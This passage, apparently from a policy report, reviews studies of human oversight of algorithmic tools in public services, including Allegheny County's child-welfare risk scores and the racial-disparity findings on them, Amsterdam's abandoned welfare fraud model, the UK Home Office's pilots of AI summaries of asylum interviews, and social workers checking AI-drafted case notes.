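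The managers' advantage might shrink if the program had better data, such as each analyst's past speed on each kind of case. In the trial, the program also both removed the managers' judgement and evened out the workload, so it is harder to say how much damage each change did.

A milder use of the same software worked better. For some cases, again chosen at random, analysts saw suggested dates for finishing each stage, which they were free to ignore. Timely completion rose by about 4 percentage points, mainly in cases that managers had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León suggest letting managers change the program's recommendations. They did not test that arrangement, but a manager who could swap a few cases between lists might be able to give the hardest ones to experienced analysts.

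## Natural experiments and interviews from agencies using risk scores

Randomised trials of risk scores are rare, so researchers also learn from accidents, such as a fault that displays wrong scores or a tool that works only in the morning. Several teams have studied the screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. They used much of the same data but didn't always reach the same conclusions.

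### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

The county introduced the tool in August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how it works. A screener reads the allegation and the family's records, then runs the tool, which uses county data on everyone named in the report, including parents, other children in the home and the alleged perpetrator. The data cover earlier child protection reports, courts, jail, other county services and the child's birth record, but not race.

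The current model predicts whether a court will remove each child from home within two years if the county investigates. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, on a scale from 1 to 20. The first version, which was in use when the software fault occurred, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and showed the higher of the two results.

State law requires the county to investigate every report that alleges abuse as the law defines it. The score therefore matters only for the other reports, which are mostly about neglect and make up 85 percent of those Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. If the boy's teacher had mentioned only his hunger, the screener could probably have chosen whether to send the report for investigation.

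What the screener sees depends on the score:

| Situation | What appears on the screen | Who can depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| A score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under | "High Risk Protocol", with no number; the default is to investigate | Only a supervisor can approve screening out |
| Low scores and no young children (the cutoffs have changed) | "Low Risk Protocol", with no number; the recommendation is to screen out | The screener, without approval |
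| Anything else | The number | There is no recommendation |

For most families the score is therefore information, as in Colorado, but the highest scores are recommendations that take effort to reject. The investigators who later visit the family don't see the score.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

For more than two years after the launch, a software fault changed some of the model's inputs. Database queries returned zero for facts that were on record, so a parent with a history could be scored as if they had none. Most of the scores were close to correct, and the wrong ones tended to be too low. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could see the correct records in the county's database.

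*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to test whether screeners followed the tool blindly. It compared the score each screener saw with a score recalculated later from corrected inputs. If screeners had simply followed the score they saw, they would have investigated families with the same displayed score equally often, whether or not it was correct.

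| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 that was correct or too high | About 30% |
| High-risk flag, all cases | 66% |
| High-risk flag shown by mistake | 57% |

Staff therefore did not follow 34 percent of all high-risk flags and 43 percent of the mistaken ones. They also seem to have been right about many of the families whose scores were too low. The county offered services to more than half of the families it investigated in the first row, compared with 15 percent in the second row.

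A longer paper on the fault by the same researchers, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), is more cautious. The errors were not random, because a query that wrongly returns zero can only hide a history that exists. The affected families therefore probably had more in their files than other families with the same displayed score. Screeners may have just read the file and listened to the caller, without ever suspecting the score. That is still a useful check on a faulty tool, but it requires accurate records and time to read them.

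The evidence on mistaken flags is much weaker, because Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 of them. With so few cases, a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so it can't be distinguished from 66 percent. A mistaken flag may even have made an investigation more likely, according to their statistical model, and investigators offered services to fewer of those families. Screeners were good at noticing danger that the score had missed, but there is little evidence that they resisted false alarms. This matters because a high-risk flag is the hardest output to override, and the family bears the burden of an unnecessary investigation.

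De-Arteaga and colleagues also wondered whether the screeners coped because many had learned the job before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) covers 76 screeners. Eleven had handled at least 300 reports both before and after the launch, 16 had joined later, and the rest were temporary or occasional staff. The newer permanent screeners followed the score more closely. Experienced screeners investigated more families, even when the score and recorded case details were the same.

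Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners compensated for wrong scores. This is mildly reassuring, but they couldn't tell whether newer or more experienced screeners made better decisions. The newer screeners also worked with experienced colleagues, so the result may not apply to an office where everyone learned the job with the score.

### Guessing what a score means

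Before the launch, staff had a three-hour training session on what predictive models are and how the county had built this one. But the screen doesn't show the reasons for a score. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed the county's workers to find out how they made sense of the scores.

Workers did not know exactly which facts the model used or how much each one counted, so they developed theories from experience. Some guessed the score before running the tool, then compared their guess with the result. They noticed, for example, that large families and families with long histories tended to score high. The theory about large families has some basis in the design, because the screen shows the household's highest score and another child can raise it.

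A worker can also learn the wrong lesson this way. While the fault was active, a failed query could have left a father's jail record out of the score. A screener who noticed that the record made no difference might have concluded that the model ignored jail records. Nothing on the screen would have corrected that mistake, and in later cases the screener might have added weight for jail records that the score already counted.

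In the boy's case, a score of 16 could reflect the earlier neglect reports about his mother or her partner's criminal record. If the partner has really left, that record should count for less. A screener who sees only the score can't make that adjustment.

The workers also wanted to know whether the child was safe now, whereas the model predicts risk up to two years ahead. Kawakami and colleagues found that workers' reliance on the score depended partly on this mismatch, and also on their knowledge of the case, how they rated the tool against their own judgement, and pressure from the organisation. A screener who overrides a high score may therefore accept that the family is at long-term risk but see nothing in the current report that calls for a visit.

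De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing screeners the model's inputs could have exposed the fault, since a screener might have spotted a zero that should have been a three. But they also suggest that screeners might have trusted the list of inputs and stopped opening the original records, which would have removed the main protection against wrong scores.

### Did the tool or the workers reduce racial disparities?

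About 13 percent of Allegheny County's population is Black, but about half of the reports the county receives involve a Black child. Three teams measured how much more often the county investigates reports about Black children, with and without the tool. The gaps below are in percentage points.

| Study | Cases compared | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Score alone (hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
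| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Reports, 2010–2019 | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Children, 2015–2018 | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Reports, 2015–2017 | 9 | 9 | 15 |

Rittenhouse and colleagues compare the county before and after the launch, assuming that the rates for Black and white families would have continued to move in parallel without the tool. The gap between those rates fell by 3.3 percentage points overall, and by 6 points among reports with the highest scores, about two thirds of the original gap. The gap in removals from home within three months also roughly halved, from 3.7 points to 1.8.

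The estimate for removals can be checked with a control group, the abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever their risk score. Adding this group gives almost the same estimate, a fall of 1.7 points, although the statistical evidence is weaker. The group can't be used to check the estimate for screening, because the county always investigates those reports.

The overall screening gap dropped sharply in the launch year and then rebounded, but the reduction among high-scoring reports lasted. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore credit much of the effect to the default for high scores, which seems to have brought in high-risk white families whom screeners had previously passed over.

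*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had followed the score automatically. After publication the county sent corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in an *Extended Analysis* of the paper. The score alone would have led to investigations of 67.9 percent of Black children and 50.0 percent of white children, while workers using the score investigated 50.2 percent and 43.1 percent.

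Part of that contrast arises because more children in total would be investigated under the hypothetical rule. Fogliato and colleagues kept the total the same, and the gap was still 15 points using the score alone, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions.

GroupLens' post about the study (2022) describes a worker who checked a family's criminal records only for signs of drug abuse and dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to the current report. The model may still count such a record. If past policing gave Black parents more of these records, workers who ignore old ones could reduce the racial disparity, even unintentionally.

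Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They are right about the county's intention, but the comparison is still useful to an agency considering making overrides harder.

The two main findings are compatible. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a smaller racial gap when workers had the tool than when they didn't. Cheng and colleagues found that workers with the tool had a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. Both could be true if the tool drew attention to white families whom workers had overlooked, and workers set aside some high scores for Black families.

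The two studies do disagree about how the gap changed between the before and after periods. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect, while Stapleton and colleagues' figures imply a fall of less than a point. The teams covered different years, and Stapleton and colleagues counted children, which gives large families more weight. Fogliato and colleagues also compared reports about Black children with all other reports, including those about other minorities.

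The size of the reduction also depends on data cleaning. In Cheng and colleagues' original data, the gap fell from 11.3 points to 9.0, but in the corrected data it fell only from 7.8 to 7.1. The evidence for a lasting overall reduction is therefore modest, although none of the three teams found that the tool widened the gap.

The correction also reversed a result about accuracy. In the original analysis, decisions based on the score alone were right for 51.0 percent of children, and workers' decisions were right for 46.5 percent. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 percent and 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. They also point out that the test measures workers' accuracy against the outcomes the model predicts, which aren't the ones workers are trying to predict.

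A smaller gap is not necessarily better for children, since an agency could achieve it by overlooking more Black children in danger. To check for this, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted reports that the county screened out although a child from the household entered foster care within six months. These fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent of reports involving Black children and from 1.5 to 1.2 percent of those involving white children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation also became less common for both groups. Such investigations became more common among abuse reports, which the score couldn't affect, so a general trend is unlikely to explain the improvement. However, entry into foster care is an imperfect proxy for harm.

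Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the Allegheny tool under contract, still work with the county, and have interests in a data consulting company. They disclose all this and publish enough detail for others to question their results, but a study by a tool's developers still needs confirmation from people with no stake in the tool. The other teams were more independent, although Chouldechova had previously led an audit of the tool's fairness.

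### A score for morning meetings only

A technical limitation created a different natural experiment in another county in the western United States. The county's screening teams met in the morning and the afternoon, but when it introduced a risk score in December 2021, the software could display the score only in the morning. Haim and Vaithianathan analysed about 130,000 observations, one for each child on each report, from October 2020 to September 2023.

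The intended design is a difference-in-differences comparison. Suppose morning teams investigated 50 percent of reports before the tool arrived and 45 percent afterwards, while afternoon teams went from 40 to 39 percent. The morning rate fell by 5 percentage points and the afternoon rate by 1, so the estimated effect of the score is a fall of 4 points. The rates can start at different levels, but the estimate is valid only if they would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

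Haim and Vaithianathan report that the score led teams to investigate fewer low-risk children but had little effect on decisions about higher-risk ones, and that its influence faded over time. The score also seemed to move some low-risk cases from formal investigation to a gentler assessment.

The researchers present a difference-in-differences model in their methods section, but concede in their discussion of limitations that unreliable time stamps made this design impossible. They couldn't tell which meetings before the launch had been in the morning, so they lacked two of the four rates needed in the example above. Instead, they adjusted statistically for the supervisor, the date and the type of report.

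The result depends heavily on those adjustments. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of cases and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average score was the same. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the score reduced investigations. Morning teams may always have investigated more, but nobody can check this without the time stamps from before the launch.

The main estimates also use far fewer than 130,000 observations. The analysis of whether the tool was available uses about 22,800, and the analysis of whether teams actually used it 6,845. Teams could choose whether to consult the score, so those who did may have differed from those who didn't. The results for low-risk children depend heavily on the adjustments:

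| Estimated effect of using the score on low-risk children | Before adjustments | With all adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Any investigation or assessment | 14 points lower | 9 points lower |
| Formal investigation | 16 points lower | 1 point lower |

The fall in all responses remains, though with weaker statistical support, but the fall in formal investigations almost disappears. The study suggests that the score had a small effect on low-risk cases, but it does not reliably measure the size of that effect. Vaithianathan also works at CSDA, the centre that built the Colorado and Northampton tools, so independent confirmation would again be useful.

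The fading effect is puzzling because teams consulted the score more often over time. They may have learned its typical results and applied them even when they didn't look at the score, or they may have opened it out of habit and ignored it. The model may also have become less accurate. Haim and Vaithianathan can't separate these explanations.

The way scores were presented may have affected decisions. The screen coloured each score from green to red. Cases just over the line from orange to red were more likely to lead to an investigation than cases just under it, although their predicted risks were almost the same. Most of the other colour changes made no difference, and one had the opposite effect, so some of this could be chance.

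Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could give the score more influence by investigating high-risk reports unless the team gives a reason not to. Allegheny's default works similarly and seems to have changed decisions there. But such a default would also give more influence to scores that are wrongly high, and the evidence that people correct errors is weakest for those scores.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

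Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications its staff should examine for errors or fraud. The city tried to remove bias from the model before relying on it. A 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw followed the project.

The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant, not including nationality or gender. Its developers trained it on the results of about 3,400 earlier investigations. In testing, they found that it wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this, because other characteristics can carry some of the same information.

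The developers responded by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. For instance, if the data contain too few migrants whose applications were in order, each of those cases can count twice. The model then associates migrants' characteristics with less risk. In tests on past data, reweighting greatly reduced the disparity.

The city then tried the model on new applications in 2023. The model was again biased, but now it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did but was no better at finding problems, and the city abandoned the project.

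A correction that balances errors among past applicants can fail if new applicants are different, or if the old investigations were a poor sample of all applications. The pilot was valuable because it revealed this before the city had used the model for years. Dropping the model didn't make the existing process fair, because caseworkers can be biased too. The city would need to measure caseworkers' wrong flags in the same way to know whether applicants were better off without the model.

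Amsterdam's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed Smart Check from early on. Its members objected to the tool's error rates. They also objected to its purpose, because they thought the city was treating people who needed help as suspects, and equal error rates would not have resolved that objection.

### Objections from families and disability advocates

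Critics of child protection scores make a similar point. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes concerns that agencies already watch some families too closely and make arbitrary decisions about them, which then become part of the data. The issue extends beyond Allegheny. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey cited in the paper found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

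One version of the objection is that two families with the same problems can receive different scores because one is poorer. A mother who gets treatment for depression through a public programme may leave a record that the county can use, while one who pays a private therapist may not.

Fogliato and colleagues' figures partly support this. Following the score alone would have meant investigating 65 percent of reports from poorer neighbourhoods and 54 percent of the others. The actual rates with the tool were 58 and 57 percent, compared with 66 and 61 percent before it. The researchers found no clear effect of the tool on this gap in their statistical model, so the gap may have narrowed for other reasons. The figures are still evidence against the claim that the tool, as workers used it, made screening harsher on poor neighbourhoods.

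The county replies that the tool uses only records that screeners could already see. This is accurate, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. Screeners rarely had time to read all those records, so some of a poor family's history used to go unread, whereas the tool uses it every time.

Disability advocates object that records of mental health treatment or disability benefits can raise a family's score. The Associated Press reported in 2023 that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against people with disabilities. The county replied that parents with disabilities may need extra support, and it had removed some disability-related data when it updated the model. A need for support is a good reason to offer services, but an investigation can end with the loss of a child, and parents who fear that may avoid treatment.

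Other agencies have tried to leave such information out. The county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied excluded direct indicators of race and disability. This prevents the model from using a diagnosis directly, but related facts can still produce a disparity, as Amsterdam found with nationality. To detect one, an agency has to compare error rates for disabled and non-disabled parents, which requires it to record disability for the audit even if the model never uses it.

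*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) notes that Allegheny commissioned an ethical review before the launch and an outside evaluation afterwards. It also cites research in which families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of algorithms, so people who oppose one use may support others. Elsewhere, Oregon's human services department halted its tool after concerns about its effect on Black families, and California's social services department abandoned its plans partly because of worries about racial equity.

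The county's most general reply is that people always make the final decision. That is a reasonable defence for most scores, since screeners clearly used their own judgement. It is weaker when a family has a mistaken high-risk flag, because the screener can't close the report without a supervisor's approval and can't see which record raised the score.

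## Pilots and interviews from agencies using generated summaries

Agencies that use generated summaries defend them much as Allegheny County defends its scores, by saying that a person always makes the decision. With a summary, the person is also supposed to notice what is wrong with the text. Whether they can do so depends on what they can compare the summary with and how much time they have.

### The asylum interview pilots

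The transcript of a UK asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office, the ministry that decides asylum claims, tested two language-model tools. One summarises the transcript for the caseworker. The other is a chatbot that finds and summarises the ministry's policy notes on conditions in particular countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports the results.

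| | Transcript summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23-minute saving was a 32 percent reduction, which implies that caseworkers spent roughly 72 minutes reviewing a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The caseworkers logged their own cases, and the ministry chose units that were available, so those units may not be typical.

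Reviewers checked quality by assessing a sample of decisions from each group with the ministry's usual procedure. A similar share passed in both groups, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool. The pilot found no sign of harm, but it doesn't rule harm out, because the evaluation gives no sample size and a small sample can hide a large effect. If reviewers had checked 50 decisions per group and 90 percent had passed, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 12 percentage points.

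The survey provides even less evidence, because only 26 caseworkers replied after the first phase of the summary pilot. Of those, 77 percent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, and 42 percent said it gave the right amount of information. Critics often quote the 23 percent who were not fully confident in the summaries, which amounts to about six people. After the second phase, only six caseworkers replied, and the ministry left out their answers.

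The summaries also had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source, and some caseworkers said the summaries saved them little time as a result.

### The summaries that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists read every summary before the pilot's caseworkers could use it. They removed the 9 percent they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This protected the claimants, but it also means the pilot can't show what caseworkers do with a bad summary.

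The break-even rule from the food-assistance experiment requires knowing how accurate a worker is without the tool, with good output, and with bad output. The pilot compared the first two, at least roughly, but had no data on accuracy with bad output, which caused the harm in the chatbot experiment.

Suppose, with invented figures, that caseworkers decide 90 percent of claims correctly without a summary or with a good one, but only 60 percent with a flawed one. If specialists remove every flawed summary, accuracy stays at 90 percent and the evaluation finds no effect. If they stop screening and 9 percent of summaries are flawed, accuracy falls to 0.91 × 90 + 0.09 × 60 = 87.3 percent, even though the tool and the caseworkers are the same.

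In interviews, no caseworker thought that the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence too, because specialists had already removed the summaries most likely to mislead. People are also poor judges of such things. In the chatbot experiment, caseworkers could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The 23 minutes cover only caseworkers' time, not the hours specialists spent screening.

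### From a screened pilot to everyday use

The summary tool is now in use, although two written answers to Parliament on 28 April conflicted. In *Asylum*, the minister, Norris (2026), said that the tool was not yet operational, but in the other answer Norris said that it had become operational on 27 April. The second answer was to a later question, so the first was probably out of date when it appeared. In October a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that caseworkers use the tools to help them navigate interview records and policy information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

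The pilot's main safeguard, having specialists screen summaries in advance, seems to be no longer in use. When an MP asked how the ministry would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers, Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim and that the ministry regularly checks the quality of interviews and decisions, but did not mention the screening.

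Specialists have instead checked a sample of summaries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a campaign group's investigation from October 2026, draws on ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from an immigration law network, gives the figures. The specialists examined 203 summaries produced between April and July, and 22 percent failed the first assessment. At a second stage they examined 56 and failed 30, which is 15 percent of the 203.

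Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but Open Rights Group could not establish exactly what counted as a failure, so the standard may have changed. If it didn't, and if the sample was random, the increase is probably real, because the margin of error for a rate of 15 percent in a sample of 203 is about 5 points. In the invented example above, accuracy would fall to 85.5 percent if 15 percent of summaries were flawed.

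Open Rights Group objects that the ministry checked only 0.3 percent of an estimated 70,000 cases. A random sample of 203 measures the error rate about as well for 70,000 cases as for 7,000, but checking so few does little to protect claimants because nearly every flawed summary stays in circulation.

Open Rights Group says both tools run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. A newer model might make fewer mistakes, but it would need its own test, and EIN reports that the ministry has no plans for an independent audit.

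It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster. Open Rights Group calculates that the ministry made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions a month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision rose by 29 percent. Staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain both changes, so the summaries may not be the cause, but the figures do show that saving minutes on one task doesn't necessarily lead to more decisions.

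### Legal objections and the ministry's replies

In March 2026, three barristers commissioned by Open Rights Group concluded that parts of this process are probably unlawful. Their opinion is not a court ruling. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* describes their reasoning.

The barristers first argue that both tools write new text, which can leave out facts that matter. A caseworker has a legal duty to consider all the relevant evidence, but may miss some of it by relying on a summary, or base the decision on a mistake of fact. The barristers also argue that the ministry has to investigate properly how accurate the tools are, whether they disadvantage some groups, and whether it could save the same time without AI.

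The ministry responds that the tools only assist caseworkers, who must still read everything, so a summary can't replace the evidence. In the campaign briefing *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that the ministry doesn't require caseworkers to check the output against the source. Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read a transcript on Monday and write the decision on Thursday with the summary open, without comparing the two.

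The requirement to read everything also makes the time saving harder to interpret. Caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, so some of the 23 minutes saved may come from quicker rereading, which would be harmless if the summary was accurate. But some may come from reading the transcript less carefully, which would weaken the safeguard the ministry relies on. The pilot did not measure the two separately.

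The barristers' strongest argument is that fairness requires the ministry to tell claimants it is using AI and to give them the summary. Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that soldiers came to her house "in March, I think". The summary records only "in March", and a medical report dates her injuries to April. A caseworker relying on the summary might see a contradiction and doubt her whole account. She could correct the mistake at once, but she isn't shown the summary. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that claimants may correct the interview record but not the summary.

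Norris told Parliament that the ministry doesn't give claimants details of its processes or tools, and that AI has not changed this. The position is consistent, but it doesn't answer the objection, because AI, unlike an ordinary tool such as a word processor, writes a new account of what the claimant said.

The ministry says it has assessed both tools for equality and that the assessments show compliance with the law. It had not published them when the barristers wrote, and in April another minister would not confirm whether it would publish the data protection assessments (Tapp, *Asylum*, 2026). The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test most other groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that nobody outside the ministry knows how the rejected 9 percent were distributed by language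 or nationality. If they were mostly interviews through an interpreter, for example, an average error rate would hide the problem.

The ministry has promised to publish updated evaluations. The borders inspector, an independent watchdog, has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its inspections for 2027, but has not confirmed that it will look at the tools.

### Social workers who record their visits

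The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, studied how social workers use tools that turn recordings of home visits into case notes. A social worker who records a visit has an advantage over someone reading a stranger's file, because the worker was there. The institute conducted 39 interviews between spring and autumn 2025, across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an advice organisation. Most were with social workers, and the rest were with managers and outside experts.

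Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* reports that almost all the social workers described benefits. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, gave examples in a February 2026 webinar, transcribed in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Some workers halved the time they spent producing documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there. Some could finish at five o'clock for the first time in years. Many felt more present with families because they weren't typing, and one used the time she saved to ask children about their day at school.

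Even enthusiasts had seen errors. One draft described symptoms of suicidal ideation that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before it reached the council's system. If she hadn't, later readers would have had good reason to act on it. Other drafts had the wrong names, or gave space to the weather and the family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

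Councils generally make the individual social worker responsible for catching such mistakes, but the workers disagreed about what this involves. Some went through the draft line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors, then pasted the text into the file. Nobody reported leaving errors in their own records, but several worried about errors in their colleagues' records, so some of them must be wrong about one or the other.

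These interviews show that serious errors occur and that at least one worker caught one, but not how often either happens. People remember striking cases, and a worker who missed an error can't report it. Bruff said that councils' own evaluations don't show this either because they mostly measure time saved. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, says 85 local authorities use the tools, so even a low error rate could affect many files.

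A council's reason for buying the tool also affects how much checking the drafts get. One council wanted to clear a backlog, and its social workers saw more people but worked the same long hours. Another wanted to improve working conditions, and its staff went home earlier. Once workers had the tool, some managers set a minimum number of people for them to see each week, which uses up the time they could have spent checking drafts.

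Dumfries and Galloway, a Scottish council, is more careful. Its social work director, Stephen Morgan, told the same webinar that staff must edit every note and copy it into the case system themselves. Line managers then look for notes that read as if a machine wrote them. Morgan accepts that editing a note can take as long as writing one. The council reported average savings of up to nine hours a week in its pilot team, but the figure came from staff reports and internal data, without a comparison group. The council trained 1,100 people and let them choose whether to use the tool. About 300 use it regularly.

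The council also has its supplier delete transcripts within 90 days. This protects families' privacy, but it means that only the first check of a note can use the original conversation. A worker who reviews the case six months later can't compare the note with what anyone said.

### Practitioners who brought their own cases

In *Empowering Social Service with AI*, Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025) watched practitioners use a tool based on GPT-4 on cases they knew. The tool could rewrite rough notes as a formal report, assess risks and strengths, or draft a plan for helping the client. The researchers, mostly at the National University of Singapore, first designed a prototype with 27 practitioners from two agencies. In May 2024, another 24 tried it in small groups, using anonymised files from recent clients.

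The practitioners were mostly satisfied with the tool's reports, and three said they could copy and paste them. But two of those three also found that the tool had played down or left out safety risks. One asked, "Where is the violence?" when looking at its assessment of a family conflict.

They could ask because they knew the family. Similarly, one practitioner rejected a family workshop because the client was reluctant to accept outside help, and another rejected a talking therapy that the client would not have been able to follow. A new worker with only the generated assessment would have had no particular reason to object to any of this.

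New workers were also among the keenest users. One had no formal training in a therapy and welcomed a draft plan as a starting point. Another thought the tool could help with a case without consulting a supervisor, but that would remove the person most likely to notice a risk the tool had left out. Several supervisors feared that juniors would stop thinking for themselves. Others were less worried, because most of the work happens face to face, where a plan copied from a machine would soon fail.

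The sessions lasted about an hour and nobody's case depended on the output, so the study can't show how carefully the same people would check a report when they were busy. The researchers also didn't count errors. The study is better evidence that checking a report relies on knowledge of the client that the document doesn't contain.

### A chatbot that caseworkers used less and less

People in focus groups use a tool because a researcher asks them to. Nava's benefits chatbot, which was used in the food-assistance experiment, also had a 14-week trial in everyday work with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen and colleagues report that about 65 percent of those with access used it. They submitted an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time.

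Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some of the reasons. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred the official website. The chatbot had no information on local shelters or hotlines. Caseworkers also wanted to see when each answer was last updated, because they were afraid of passing on outdated rules.

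Most of these reasons are sensible, and worrying about outdated rules is the kind of caution a safeguard needs. But the reasons also limit how far the experiment's results apply in an office, where accurate advice can help only the caseworkers who open the chatbot. In the experiment, the advice raised scores when it appeared beside every question. Use was higher at sites that did quick intakes than at sites that did long-term case management, and the heaviest users worked where managers and colleagues encouraged it.

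The trial tested whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome. The results suggested that it did, but they were inconclusive because the groups were small and fewer people answered the final survey. Nava deserves credit for publishing the decline, since it built the chatbot and led the evaluation.

With summaries, low use may be less of a risk than use without checking. A draft note arrives after every recorded visit and saves caseworkers work as soon as they accept it, whereas they have to go out of their way to ask a chatbot something.

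### What a check requires

A worker can check a summary against the recording, the transcript or their own memory. Memory is the quickest to use and is probably how the false mention of suicidal ideation was caught, but it fades.

Comparing the summary with the transcript is more reliable but slow. Suppose a home visit lasts an hour and people speak about 150 words a minute. The transcript would be 9,000 words long and take about 38 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. If the worker would have needed 45 minutes to write the note, using the summary with a full check saves 7 minutes, before any corrections. With a two-minute skim, it saves 43 minutes. Social workers' reports of time saved may vary so much because some of the savings come from checking less.

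The two checks also find different errors. Skimming can catch a wrong name or an implausible statement, but it is unlikely to catch an omission or a plausible error, such as "The partner has now left the home". Plausible errors need checking against the source, so the missing references in the Home Office pilot made them harder to catch.

To catch omissions, a worker could write down the three or four most important points after a visit, before opening the draft, and then check the draft for each one. In the boy's case, the list might include that he was quiet at school. This would take a couple of minutes, and the worker would not have to rely on the draft for what to check. None of these agencies has reported testing this method.

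How well a required check works therefore depends on the time and materials staff are given to do it. HMRC had a useful check on its flight data but moved it to the end of the process when it ran short of skilled staff. A check on summaries is even easier to lose, because workers under pressure can shorten it a little each week without anyone deciding to drop it, and the record will look the same.

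### What is lost when nobody writes the note

Even a perfect check of a generated summary wouldn't replace the thinking a worker does while writing. The British Association of Social Workers, in comments that CARE reports, argues that writing helps social workers make sense of what they have heard. The boy's social worker might type "partner left a while ago", realise that this is too vague, and ring the mother to ask for a date. If she read a fluent draft instead, she might not think to ask.

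This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly opinion, and it is mixed. The director of the centre that worked with Tan and colleagues asked whether the tool might "disable our ability to make assessments". Yet some practitioners there said seeing a case sorted into categories made them think about it more. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, by Joung, Nam and colleagues, four South Korean social workers used an AI note-taker for two weeks and said it brought up information they had missed in the interview.

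Notes that workers write themselves aren't always thoughtful, either. Morgan said that his became shorter and less informative as his workload grew. A tired worker who types three lines at nine in the evening may reflect little, and the recording would at least have kept the child's own words. The loss of reflection is probably greatest for assessments, where the writer has to weigh facts against each other, and smallest for meeting minutes.

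An agency could test whether workers understand a family less well when they edit a generated draft than when they write up the visit themselves. It would choose at random which visits workers write up, and a week later someone would ask each worker, without letting them check the file, what worried them about the family and what they still needed to know. If workers who had only edited a draft remembered less or had fewer questions, the agency would know what it was losing in exchange for the time saved.

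### What carers expect from human review

People who depend on social care also want someone to check. For *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,127 carers in England and analysed answers from 1,102 of them. About half looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment.

Each carer read about Alex, who has trouble moving around and asks the council for help. A social worker visits for an hour, and Alex becomes tearful. In one version, the social worker types notes. In another, software records the visit and writes a summary, which the social worker reviews and corrects. In the third, the social worker uses the software's summary without checking it. The researchers assigned the versions at random. The table gives the percentage of carers who agreed with each statement minus the percentage who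 disagreed.
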